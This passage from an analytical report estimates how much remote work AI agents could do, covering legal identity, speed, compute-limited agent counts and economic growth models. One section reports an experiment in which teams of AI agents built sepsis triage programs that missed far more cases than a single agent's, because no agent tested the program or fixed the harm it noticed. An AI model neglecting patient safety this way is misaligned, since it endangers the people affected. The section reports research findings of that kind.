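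### Agents with and without a principal

The size of the whole correction depends mainly on whether the agent has a principal.

| What legal identity provides | Agent with a principal | Agent without a principal |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Bind the principal | Bind nobody, unless the agent controls a company |
| Liability | The principal can be sued | Nobody obvious to sue |
| Money | The principal's account, within set limits | At most a cryptocurrency wallet |
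| Licences | A licensed person working for the principal signs | None |
| Websites | The principal's logins, where the site accepts agents | Sites that do not ask who the user is |

Estimates of reach cover existing work, nearly all of which already has an employer or client who could act as the AI's principal. Little therefore needs to be subtracted for work that requires a legal person.

With a hired helper and an electronic lock, the agent's reach in the property manager's 40-hour week was 95%, and the share of human hours replaced was 70%. The three hours of drafting leases and notices need no deduction, because the agent can conclude a lease on behalf of the property company. If a licensed broker at the company spends an hour a week checking what the agent has prepared, reach stays at 95% but the share replaced falls to 67.5%. If the insurer's website also blocks agents, and a person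 has to spend half an hour submitting the claims, reach falls to about 94% and the share replaced to about 66%.

Without a principal, the agent could still write a budget for a hypothetical building, but it would have no job, because no owner has appointed it to keep rent accounts or answer tenants. An owner who hired it directly would become its principal for that work. An agent with no principal can sell only work that strangers will accept from an unidentified seller and pay for in cryptocurrency. This case is relevant to what an AI could do independently of any company, but it is the wrong basis for estimating how much work companies could hand over.

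#### The North Korean IT workers

Legal identity matters even to people who can do the digital work. The US Justice Department has prosecuted schemes in which North Korean IT workers obtained remote jobs at American companies. Many were skilled enough to be hired and keep their jobs, but sanctions bar US companies from knowingly employing them. So they needed other people to supply American identities, a presence in the country and accounts that could receive their pay.

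One of those people was Christina Chapman of Arizona, who received a prison sentence of eight and a half years in July 2025. According to the department, the scheme used the stolen identities of 68 Americans, affected 309 US companies and brought in more than $17 million. The workers depended on people inside the United States, whom the authorities could find and prosecute. Someone who counted only the tasks in these jobs would miss that dependence and conclude that the workers could do them from abroad without help.

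The comparison with AI is imperfect. The cases include only schemes that investigators discovered, and the workers were humans who could pass for ordinary applicants. They also had an organisation behind them, but it was no use to them in the American job market because US companies may not do business with it. An agent likewise takes on its principal's restrictions along with its rights. One working for JURIST's commentator in Iran would have had no better access to RentAHuman's paid tasks than the commentator did.

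## Accounting for speed, numbers and copying

An agent with a principal, a hired helper and an electronic lock can get about 95% of the property manager's work done. The figure would be the same whether the agent took a minute or a week to do the rent accounts, and whether it looked after one building or a thousand, because reach depends mainly on which tasks an agent can get done. Speed and numbers change the volume of work. They also lower its cost, which makes it worthwhile to do some work that nobody pays for today and that is missing from teleworkability figures.

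### How fast agents are at the same work

Few comparisons have timed agents and people on the same digital tasks, and the results depend on how the agent accesses the work. Agents are fastest when they can read and write text or code directly. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 took minutes to do robot programming that had taken people hours.

In ordinary desktop software, an AI agent's speed advantage can disappear because it has to find buttons, open menus and wait for windows to load. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (March 2026) reports that on OSWorld, a benchmark of such tasks, the best agent succeeded 72.7% of the time and people 72.4%. But agents needed 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as people, and each step took longer as the task went on. The analysis concludes that an agent working this way is no faster than a person and may be slower.

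For code and documents, the same analysis puts one agent's output at 10 to 100 times a person's. In an essay quoted in *Counting AGIs*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the same range for how much faster than people future models could absorb information and act. Neither estimate comes from a timed test like those on OSWorld.

The property manager's agent could therefore draft reports to owners very quickly but enter claims on an insurer's website slowly. If the insurer let software submit claims without the web form, the agent would submit them faster with no improvement in the model.

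Speed also helps little if the work isn't good enough to use. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises a November 2026 test in which Kelly Hong gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the group's standard for an employee, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on its index of AI capabilities.

### What METR's time horizons measure

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long skilled people take to do it. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the horizon was about an hour. On METR's largely software-based tasks, the horizon is doubling about every 3.6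 months.

A 27-hour horizon means that the agent succeeds at half of the tasks that would take a person 27 hours. It doesn't measure the agent's speed, and the agent might take 20 minutes or two days on such a task. A company that needs nine successes out of ten has to give the agent shorter tasks.

The exact length is also uncertain. METR treats the average time of the people who completed a task as its true difficulty, although often only a few people tried it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis without treating those averages as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so 27 hours could become as little as 12 or as much as 62.

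Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people they tested on coding and optimisation. Models did less well on tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

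Horizons on ordinary company work may be much shorter. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons projected from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam attributes the gap to real work being far messier than a benchmark. Part of it may also come from the projection method, since other people made the projections by extending METR's measurements.

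### One job, 100 times faster

Suppose that 90% of a job is digital and an agent does that part 100 times faster than a person. The other 10% takes as long as before. The digital part now takes 0.9 ÷ 100 = 0.009 of the original time, so the whole job takes 0.109 of it and runs about 9 times faster. In general:

speed-up of the whole job = 1 ÷ ((1 − d) + d ÷ s)

Here d is the digital share of the job's time and s is how many times faster the agent does that part. Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law. When d is 90%, the result cannot exceed 10, however fast the agent is.

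People may also have to check or repair what the agent produces, and this reduces the gain more than a slower agent would in most cases:

| What happens to the digital 90% | Share of original time left | Whole job runs faster by |
|---|---|---|
| Done instantly | 0.100 | 10 times |
| Done 100 times faster | 0.109 | 9.2 times |
| Done 10 times faster | 0.190 | 5.3 times |
| Done 100 times faster, then checked by a person in a tenth of the old time | 0.199 | 5.0 times |
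| Done 100 times faster, but a person has to redo a quarter of it | 0.334 | 3.0 times |

A company whose agent is already 100 times faster than a person therefore gains almost nothing from making it 1,000 times faster. It gains much more if the agent's work needs less checking.

The property manager's job is less digital. At 100 times the speed, the agent's 29 hours take about 17 minutes, but the other 11 hours don't shrink, so the whole job is done about 3.5 times as fast. The company could shorten the calendar time further by sending four helpers to inspect four flats at once, but this would not reduce the helpers' combined hours. A whole economy may face the same limit if physical work cannot speed up too.

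### How many agents could run at once

The number of agents that can run at the same time is a division:

agents at once = total computing capacity ÷ capacity each agent needs

In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimated how many agents could run, counting each continuously running session of a model as one agent. They projected 2025–2027 shipments of high-bandwidth memory, a component whose supply limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. They converted those shipments into an equivalent number of NVIDIA GB300 chips, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run.

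The chips could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on the most capable models, according to the summary in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. Li and Bye's central estimate was 1.9 billion agents with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient model.

The second number is so much larger because the capacity each agent needs varies greatly with the model and the chip. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* explains that a chip works on many sessions at once, and that each step takes roughly as long as the slower of two operations, doing the calculation or moving data from memory. A chip with fast memory can therefore run more agents than its raw computing power suggests. NVIDIA reports 57.5 agents for each GB300 chip and 1.4 for each older H200. These figures come from a benchmark by the testing company Artificial Analysis, which replays recorded coding sessions and counts how many agents a system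 can serve without falling below a required speed.

A chip can usually serve fewer agents if each one has to respond faster. Multiplying the largest published number of agents by the highest published speed overstates their total output, because the same chips cannot deliver both.

Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the capacity to run agents on all the chips sold to date rose 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while raw computing power rose 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore run about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier. The estimate uses an index that covers memory and communication between chips as well as computing power. Li (2026) introduced the index in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. Epoch AI expects the growth to slow.

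#### Compared with human remote workers

Hours are a better unit than headcount for comparing agents with workers, because an agent can run for all 168 hours of the week. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures for 2025 imply that Americans teleworked about 940 million hours a week.

| Who | Number | Hours per week |
|---|---|---|
| US teleworkers, counting only hours at home (2025) | 35.4 million | 0.94 billion |
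| US knowledge workers, at 40 hours each | 100 million | 4 billion |
| Agents on the most capable models, low estimate | 33 million | 5.5 billion |
| Agents on the most capable models, high estimate | 171 million | 29 billion |
| Agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.9 billion | 319 billion |

Agents on the best models could thus work 6 to 30 times as many hours as Americans now work from home. But the chips would serve the whole world, while the telework figure covers only the United States. Companies also use chips for other work, such as training new models, and may not finish the data centres in time. If only a fifth of the capacity ran agents, the ratio would fall to between 1 and 6.

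Agents and people also get different amounts of work done in an hour. An agent that writes code might do a week's work in that time, while one clicking through an old accounting program might do less than a person would. The table shows that the supply of agents is unlikely to hold back the automation of remote work for long, but it doesn't show how much useful work they would do.

### What copying adds, and why copies fail together

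A property company that wants a thousand more human managers has to advertise, interview and train. If it has one AI agent that does the job well, it can run a thousand copies as soon as it has the computing capacity. Each copy has the same skills, and a correction to the agent's instructions can reach all of them the same afternoon.

Local knowledge doesn't transfer as easily. The first agent may have learned that the caretaker at one building answers messages only before nine, but that doesn't help with the other 999 buildings. Each building also needs its own caretaker, so a thousand agents still depend on a thousand people who are willing to inspect the pipes.

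Copies can also make several attempts at one task, which slightly widens the range of tasks they can complete. Suppose a model succeeds at a task half the time and a reliable test can identify a correct result. If the attempts were independent, at least one of four would succeed 94% of the time (1 − 0.5⁴). Software often comes with such a test, but there is none for a letter to an upset tenant.

But the attempts may not be independent. A model could have a 50% success rate because it always succeeds at half the tasks and always fails at the other half. Four copies, or four thousand, would still succeed at only half. Real models fall between these extremes, so a company should measure how much repeated attempts help before relying on them.

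A different model used for the second attempt may repeat the first model's error, because models from different companies share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of questions, when two models both got the answer wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two random wrong guesses on a four-option question would match a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them.

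Copying changes how mistakes spread. A bookkeeper who misunderstands a tax rule gets it wrong for perhaps 30 clients, and a colleague with different training may notice. If a thousand copies of one agent misunderstand the rule, all their clients' returns are wrong in the same way, and another copy that checks the returns may well approve them. Once somebody finds the mistake, though, one correction fixes every copy, which no firm can do with a thousand bookkeepers.

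### When nobody in the team checks the result

Large jobs need agents that work together, and a team can do worse than one of its members working alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked a single agent and a team of nine (a project manager and eight programmers) to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. All the agents in a team ran on the same model.

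The instructions required a program that caught at least 95% of sepsis cases and kept the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Treating only 27 of those 28, the fewest that would meet the 95% target, and discharging everyone else would still have cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

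With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's programs caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's programs. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 1 to 5 points for the two weaker models.

Srinivasan and colleagues trace most of this to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on human bystanders, who are less likely to help when others are present. Each programmer wrote one part of the program. Teams were less likely than a single agent to run the finished program on real data, so they noticed fewer missed cases. When they did notice, they were less likely to fix the problem, which was often outside anyone's assigned part.

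To test this explanation, the researchers had another model read every agent's transcript and record whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. Across the five models, the single agent's advantage was 24 points. After the researchers controlled for these three behaviours, it shrank to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant.

Having agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. A group chat helped somewhat with the more capable models. The most effective approach was to put one programmer in charge of the whole program's safety, with authority to change anyone's code, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements first.

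The results were less clear on a second task, a program that recommends news articles. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models, and diffusion of responsibility explained less of the difference. A company therefore can't assume that a team that performs safely on one task will also do so on another.

These experiments covered only Claude models and focused more on safety than productivity. The researchers also chose tasks with conflicting goals, which are less common in bookkeeping than in medicine. An earlier paper by Shen and colleagues, the source of the two programming tasks, found that AI organisations were more effective than single agents but less aligned, meaning less faithful to the behaviour their developers intended. Still, nine agents do not simply do nine times the work of one at the same quality. Someone must be responsible for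 the combined work, either an agent with the authority to take that on or a person whose hours should be included in the estimate.

### Work that does not divide

Much remote work consists of separate tasks. A thousand agents can keep the books of a thousand clients without communicating with each other. Research is different, because a result is useful only the first time it is found.

*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) starts from a difference between production and research. A factory that doubles its workers, machines and land can at least make twice as many goods by doing everything twice, but two research teams that write the same paper produce only one paper's worth of results. More researchers speed up progress only if somebody can divide the research into different useful tasks, have people or agents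 do them at the same time, and fit the results together.

The standard models of economic growth already assume that each extra researcher adds less than the one before. But in those models, enough researchers can still make progress as fast as one likes. Trammell considers this implausible and proposes a ceiling:

effective research effort = the smaller of (effort available, effort that current methods can divide and recombine)

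Trammell's example is a robot factory that wants to double its productivity. Engineers have to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times. They will not finish in ten minutes, however many engineers join the team. A good enough simulator of the production line would let them test many ideas at once, which would raise the limit on how fast they could improve productivity.

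AI research also has sequential steps, since parts of a training run have to wait for earlier parts. More chips allow more experiments at the same time, but only advances such as faster chips make a single experiment finish sooner. Researchers must also avoid repeating one another's work and learn from one another's results. Trammell expects AIs to be much better at this than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs immediately. That could greatly increase how many can work together, though not without limit.

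Similarity between copies is again a weakness. Trammell argues that copies of Claude Fable 5 would share the same biases even if each were as clever as Einstein, and that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. But developers could eventually make copies differ more than people do, because a neural network is easier to alter than a brain.

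Nobody has measured the point at which adding more agents stops helping. Trammell suggests giving ever larger groups of agents a well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and seeing when extra agents start to duplicate work. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam is also sceptical that running large numbers of agents in parallel will greatly increase what AI can do.

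The ceiling matters most for single large projects. It matters much less for estimates of reach, because most existing digital work consists of jobs that people already do in parallel. For those jobs, the number of useful agents depends on how much work customers want done.

### Work that nobody is paid to do

Customers may not have enough existing work to keep all these agents busy. Li and Bye calculate that a fifth of the computing capacity would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year if it served paying customers at current prices. The leading AI developers' revenue would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 even if it kept growing fivefold a year. Unless customers find much more for agents to do, prices will have to fall or chips will sit idle.

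Some of the demand comes from work that people used to do. In a survey of 1,106 employed Americans by Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos, one in five said that AI now did work they had once handed to a coworker or contractor. But cheap agents also make it worthwhile to do work that no one has been paid to do before. For example, an agent could read all of a company's invoices, while an auditor checks only a sample because reading them all would cost too much.

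For example, on 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had reported the flaws after auditing PHP with models from OpenAI and Google, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). PHP's code is public, so people could have done the same audits without AI, but reading a very large body of code thoroughly takes specialists thousands of hours.

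Suppose a program has a million lines of code and a specialist can carefully read 200 lines an hour. A full audit would take 5,000 hours and cost $750,000 at $150 an hour. If the program's owner would pay at most $50,000, the audit never happens, so surveys of what people do at work don't include it.

Now suppose an agent can do the audit with $100,000 of computing, which is still too much. Epoch AI estimates from five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If auditing followed the same trend, the computing would cost about $7,700 a year later. A specialist might need another 50 hours, or $7,500, to confirm which of the reported flaws are real. The audit would then be worth doing at a total of about $15,200, with the specialist accounting for about half the cost. After one more year,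 the computing would cost about $600, and nearly all the expense would be the specialist's time.

Finding a flaw also creates work for others. PHP's developers had to write the fixes, and the people who run websites had to install them. News of the flaws leaked early, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites (TechTarget, *PHP2Shell postmortem*, 2026). Attackers can also use AI to look for flaws, so some of this new work goes into defending against their efforts.

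The owner would have paid no more than $50,000 for the audit, so it would be a mistake to value it at the $750,000 that people would have charged. That gap is why nobody had done the audit before. An audit can be worth more than its buyer would pay if it also benefits people who don't pay. PHP is free, and millions of websites gain from a safer version, so an audit of it could be worth far more to all of them together than to anyone who might have commissioned it.

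The calculation of reach also excludes new work. If the property manager's agent compares every old lease with current law at night, the company may benefit a lot, but the agent's reach over the manager's 40 hours is still 95%. An estimate should list this work separately, with its value and the human hours it still needs.

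## How much output the reachable work could add

An agent that can do a third of an economy's work could raise output by more or less than a third, depending on how well plentiful digital work can make up for on-site work that remains just as scarce. A hospital with unlimited record-keeping but no extra nurses treats about as many patients as before. A software company with unlimited programming could grow many times over, even with the same number of cleaners.

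Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is below 1, the scarcer kind of work holds output back. If it is above 1, spending shifts towards whatever has become cheap, and output can keep rising. In the Epoch AI analysis, Barnett gives a historical example of each. Farming made up most of the economy in many pre-industrial societies, but its share shrank as machines took over the work, and it is now 1–2% of US output. In industrial Britain, powered looms and spinning machines made textile production far more efficient, and the industry's share of the economy grew.

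### Barnett's production function

A production function is a formula for how much an economy produces from given inputs. Barnett used a common one:

Y = A[αR^ρ + (1 − α)N^ρ]^(1/ρ), where σ = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ)

Y is output, R is the amount of remote work, N is all other work and A is a general productivity multiplier. The weight of remote work, α, is 0.34, based on Barnett's count of tasks. The exponent ρ is another way of expressing σ. If A, R and N all start at 1, output also starts at 1, and raising R shows how output changes when AI supplies more remote work.

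Barnett's pessimistic case has σ = 0.5, so ρ = 1 − 1/0.5 = −1. The function becomes:

Y = 1 ÷ (0.34/R + 0.66/N)

As R grows without limit, 0.34/R approaches zero. With N still at 1, output approaches 1 ÷ 0.66 = 1.52, and adding more agents cannot raise output above that limit.

People who lose remote jobs can take on-site ones, which raises N. Of every 100 workers, 34 start in remote work and 66 in other work. If half of the 34 move, there are 83 people in other work, so N = 83 ÷ 66 = 1.26, and the ceiling rises to 1.26 ÷ 0.66 = 1.9. This is the basis for Barnett's statement that output could double even under pessimistic assumptions.

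The optimistic case has σ = 10, so ρ = 0.9. For a thousandfold rise in R:

- R^ρ = 1,000^0.9 = 501
- αR^ρ + (1 − α)N^ρ = 0.34 × 501 + 0.66 = 171
- Y = 171^(1/0.9) ≈ 300

The same function gives the following results for other values, with nobody changing jobs:

| Remote work multiplied by | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 4 | σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.19 | 1.44 | 2.2 | 3.5 | 3.8 |
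| 100 | 1.19 | 1.51 | 4.8 | 26 | 31 |
| 1,000 | 1.19 | 1.51 | 10 | 240 | 300 |

When σ is 0.5, a tenfold increase in remote work brings most of the possible gain in output. The world's chips could soon run enough agents to supply 6 to 30 times as many hours as Americans now telework, so at this σ, chips beyond that would add almost nothing. The number of agents matters a great deal only if σ is around 1 or higher.

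Barnett considers the optimistic case more likely, though he specifies the gain only as more than tenfold. Over a decade, a tenfold rise would mean growth of over 25% a year, and a doubling just over 7%. He imagines remote work increasing by a factor of 100 to 1,000, which would take tens of billions of digital workers.

Weighting Barnett's tasks by pay would raise α to about 43%. But the function leaves out machines, buildings and land, and only about two thirds of national income goes to labour. With those included, remote work would account for about 29% of the whole economy (0.43 × 2/3), and the ceiling at σ = 0.5 would be about 1.4 times current output.

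### The case for a high elasticity

Barnett's main evidence comes from 2020, when roughly a third of US workers switched to working from home. If a third of the on-site workers in the production function switch to remote work, N falls to 0.67 and R rises to 1.65. Output then drops by 16% if σ is 0.5, but by only 1% if σ is 10.

Actual US output fell by about 9% between the last quarter of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. Millions of people had also stopped working altogether, and Barnett thinks this may explain most of the fall. If so, the move to remote work itself reduced output only a little, which suggests a high σ. He fitted the function to US data since 2008 and got a value of 12.9, which he advised readers to take "with a huge grain of salt".

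His other evidence is indirect. Economists have often estimated how easily workers with and without a college education can replace one another, which is relevant because college-educated people are more likely to have jobs they can do remotely. A review of 682 such estimates found that most were between 1 and 3. It also found that studies with low estimates were more likely to be published, and correcting for this suggested a true value of about 4. In the table above, a σ of 4 gives almost as much growth as a σ of 10.

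For a lower bound, Barnett chose food because it is very hard to replace. A starving person gains little from a better refrigerator. Economists often set the elasticity between food and other goods at around 0.5.

Barnett also suggests that output may have held up in 2020 because far more than a third of work can be done remotely, and people had been going to the office for a small gain in productivity. He argues that this would not change his conclusion, since a larger remote share also means more work for AI to take over. But it does change the size of the gain. If σ is 0.5 and 60% of work is remote, the ceiling is 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5, which is large but far below 300.

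### Why the elasticity may fall as remote work grows

A March 2025 post on the EA Forum, *Comment on Barnett (2025)*, disputes both the evidence and the model. The tasks that moved online in 2020 were probably the easiest ones to move, so they are weak evidence about the tasks that did not. Barnett's estimate also does not account for the US government's heavy spending to support the economy. Both problems make σ look higher than it is.

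The critic also doubts that 0.5 is a lower bound. The figure for food comes from research on inflation in developing countries and seems to rest largely on intuition. Studies of how US industries substitute one purchased input for another often find values close to zero, which would mean that a bakery with twice as many ovens but no extra flour bakes hardly any more bread.

The model's critic objects that σ describes small changes around today's mix of work and need not stay the same when remote work increases a thousandfold. The critic shows this with an economy of two firms, one doing accounting and the other bricklaying. Both use some remote and some on-site work, and neither can substitute one kind of work for the other. But customers will readily buy more accounting and less bricklaying if accounting gets cheaper, so σ for the economy as a whole starts at just over 10.

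In this example accounting makes up 34% of output. Three quarters of its costs are for remote work and one quarter for on-site work, while bricklaying has the opposite proportions. When AI makes remote work plentiful, accounting becomes cheap, customers switch to it, and the on-site workers leave bricklaying to support the accountants. Growth ends when nearly all of them have moved. On-site work accounted for 58% of the original costs, and accounting needs 25 cents' worth for each dollar of output, so the limit is about 0.58 ÷ 0.25 = 2.3 times the original output. (The post gives the initial remote share as 34%, but these proportions imply 42%.)

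Output stalls at 2.3 even though these customers are willing to give up houses for tax returns, which favors growth. If on-site work makes up only 1% of accounting costs, output grows about 50-fold. So the small physical parts of mainly digital jobs can determine how much output grows, even though they barely affect an estimate of reach. The property manager's job requires somebody on site for 11 of 40 hours, or 27.5%, close to the proportion that stopped growth at 2.3.

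The example proves only that a high σ can fall quickly, and the critic chose its numbers to produce that result. Real firms can redesign their work when one input becomes very cheap. For example, an accounting client could put sensors on its warehouse shelves and need fewer stock counts. Such changes raise σ over years, so data from the first months of the pandemic would not reflect them.

### What the pandemic can show about AI

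An accountant who started working from home in March 2020 did the same job in a different place, which left the economy with as much accounting and bricklaying as before. The shift to remote work showed that many tasks depend less on location than employers had thought. It did not test whether a large increase in accounting could make up for a shortage of bricklayers, which is what σ measures in Barnett's forecast.

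The people who went home in 2020 also kept their accounts, licences and contacts, and could still rely on colleagues on site. An agent has these only if a principal or a hired helper provides them. An AI's remote work would therefore probably replace on-site work less well than the small fall in output that year suggests.

Unlike these workers, AI could be copied enough times to advise every novice on a building site. If this advice made on-site workers more productive, N would rise along with R, and output could exceed the ceiling even with a low σ. The pandemic offers no evidence on how large this effect might be.

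### Weak links

Economists who expect a low σ often describe production as a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. The idea goes back to Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory, named after the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply it to automation in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They assume that an economy needs every task in a fixed set, with an elasticity of 0.3 between them.

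If AI performs some tasks without limit and everything else stays the same, output is multiplied by:

(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here s is the share of the economy's income that those tasks earned beforehand. The ceiling is the same as in Barnett's function, with s in place of α. Software earns about 2% of US GDP, so unlimited software would add only about 2% to output if σ is 0.5, and less if σ is 0.3.

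Jones and Tonetti also consider all cognitive work, which they describe as anything a remote worker with a computer could do. They assume it earns half of labour income, or a third of GDP. Unlimited cognitive work then raises output by about 19% if σ is 0.3 and by 50% if σ is 0.5. Barnett's optimistic forecast starts from almost the same share, so nearly all the difference between a gain of 19% and a 300-fold increase comes from σ.

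Their evidence for a low value includes income from computers as a share of the private business sector's output. This share rose to about 4.3% during the dot-com boom, then fell to 3.0%, although computing power had grown enormously. If computers could easily replace other inputs, the share should have risen as computers became cheaper. Estimates of how easily machines in general can replace workers also tend to be below 1, and they averaged 0.3 in one literature review.

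These data are better than data from a few months of 2020, but they describe machines that people had to operate. An AI agent answers tenants' letters by itself, which a cheaper computer did not, so past computers may be a poor guide to how widely an agent can replace other inputs.

#### When the weak links disappear

The 19% is a one-time gain that assumes a fixed list of automated tasks, but AI might automate more tasks over time. With σ at 0.3, unlimited output in 95% of the economy would multiply total output by about 3.6 (20^0.43). Growth would then slow to the rate at which people get better at the remaining 5%. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that may need people for decades include running a kindergarten classroom, rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. A software-only agent could do little of any of these tasks.

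They also simulated an economy in which automation helps researchers find new ideas, which in turn speed up automation. If machines keep improving at the pace typical of American business since 1950, simulated incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than they would be with constant growth. If machines throughout the economy instead improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

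The historical data behind these scenarios are fragile. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge how far each had been automated in different years, a measurement they call "heroic". If the true pace of automation since 1950 was half ChatGPT's estimate, machines' minimum advantage over people in yearly improvement falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1.

The long record of steady growth is also a reason for caution. Average US income has grown by about 2% a year since the 1870s, a period that included electrification, the car, antibiotics and the internet. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) points out that AI will not create more land or natural resources, and that organisations and politics may be slow to adapt.

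Critics think the model leaves too much out. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) objects to the fixed set of tasks and argues that the slow growth comes almost entirely from the assumed elasticity and hardly at all from the pace of automation. Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, proposes adding digital workers as a separate input that grows with investment, because the slow growth of human labour is the main thing limiting growth in the model. Digital workers would help where the weak links are digital tasks, but would help less with physical work such as wiring a building. Coey also suggests that better machines might make people more productive at the tasks that remain.

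Economists' forecasts also differ mainly over what capable AI would do to the economy. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that this question explained more of the disagreement among experts than how fast they expected AI to progress. Better benchmarks of AI capability are therefore unlikely to settle the argument.

### Automating all but the last part of a job

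The same disagreement appears within single jobs. In May 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that if AI automates 90% of a job, "then everyone does the 10 percent of the job". In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans asks when that would happen and when employers would instead need fewer people.

Some of the added output could come from people doing their remaining tasks better. Gans and Avi Goldfarb have studied jobs in which a person divides a fixed amount of time among several essential tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the person can spend more time on the others and improve their quality. For example, a lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents can spend longer on strategy, and a better strategy makes the whole case worth more. Counting only the automated hours leaves out this gain, because it comes from the hours the person still works.

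The other part is demand. If an agent does the property manager's 29 digital hours, the manager has time for the on-site work of about three and a half times as many buildings, but the city does not have that many buildings to manage. Cheaper management might persuade some owners to hire a manager for the first time, and the rest of the freed time is useful only if managers move to other work. This is why Barnett's ceiling rises from 1.52 to 1.9 when half the displaced workers change jobs.

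Changing jobs can be difficult even when there is plenty of on-site work, because a bookkeeper, for example, cannot become an electrician in a month. Gans also expects firms to reorganize jobs, for example by having one person handle all the client meetings and another check AI output. A forecast that keeps today's occupations fixed would leave out both the gains from these changes and the difficulty of making them.

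### Fields that matter more than their wages

These calculations all weight work by current wages. Some fields have a *strategic weight* far greater than their share of wages, because their results change what the rest of the economy can do or how safe it is.

AI research is the clearest example. If 20,000 researchers earn $500,000 a year each, their combined pay is $10 billion, a third of one percent of what people earn in the 44 occupations behind *GDPval*. Automating their work would therefore hardly change a wage-weighted estimate of reach. But if the automated research produced robots that could do a quarter of on-site work, the share of work open to AI in Barnett's function would rise from 34% to about 50%. At σ = 0.5, the ceiling on output would rise from 1.52 to about 2, a gain worth many times the researchers' pay.

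Figures from Anthropic suggest that AI research has weak links too. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that the company's engineers shipped an average of eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Yet according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic's August risk report stated that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast, even though Claude wrote a large majority of the new production code. Writing code is only part of research, and engineers still have to decide which experiments to try and wait for them to run.

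Software security matters because of AI's risks. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because damage to a single link can be very harmful. An AI better than any human at software engineering could help somebody hack the financial system or a virology lab.

The production function shows the same imbalance between gains and losses. If software is 2% of the economy and σ is 0.5, unlimited software raises output by about 2%. If attackers disable nine tenths of the software, output falls to 1 ÷ (0.02/0.1 + 0.98) = 0.85 of its former level, a loss of 15%. Real losses could be smaller if people quickly found ways to work without the software, or larger if the failure spread to power and payments.

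Wage totals can also omit the value of free software such as PHP entirely. An estimate of reach should list fields like these separately, with the systems each one affects, without adjusting the wage-weighted total. Nobody has measured a multiplier that would convert a security engineer's salary into the value of the damage the engineer prevents.

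## A worked estimate, checked against paid remote projects

The corrections for in-person work, legal identity and hired help fit into one formula:

reach = D(1 − p)(1 − i) + (1 − D)h

- D is the share of tasks that are digital.
- p is the part of the digital work that also needs somebody on site, in ways that task lists leave out.
- i is the part of the digital work that needs a legal person the agent cannot supply.
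- h is the part of the physical work that the agent can get done through hired people or machines.

The formula leaves out speed and copying, which change the volume of work but barely affect reach.

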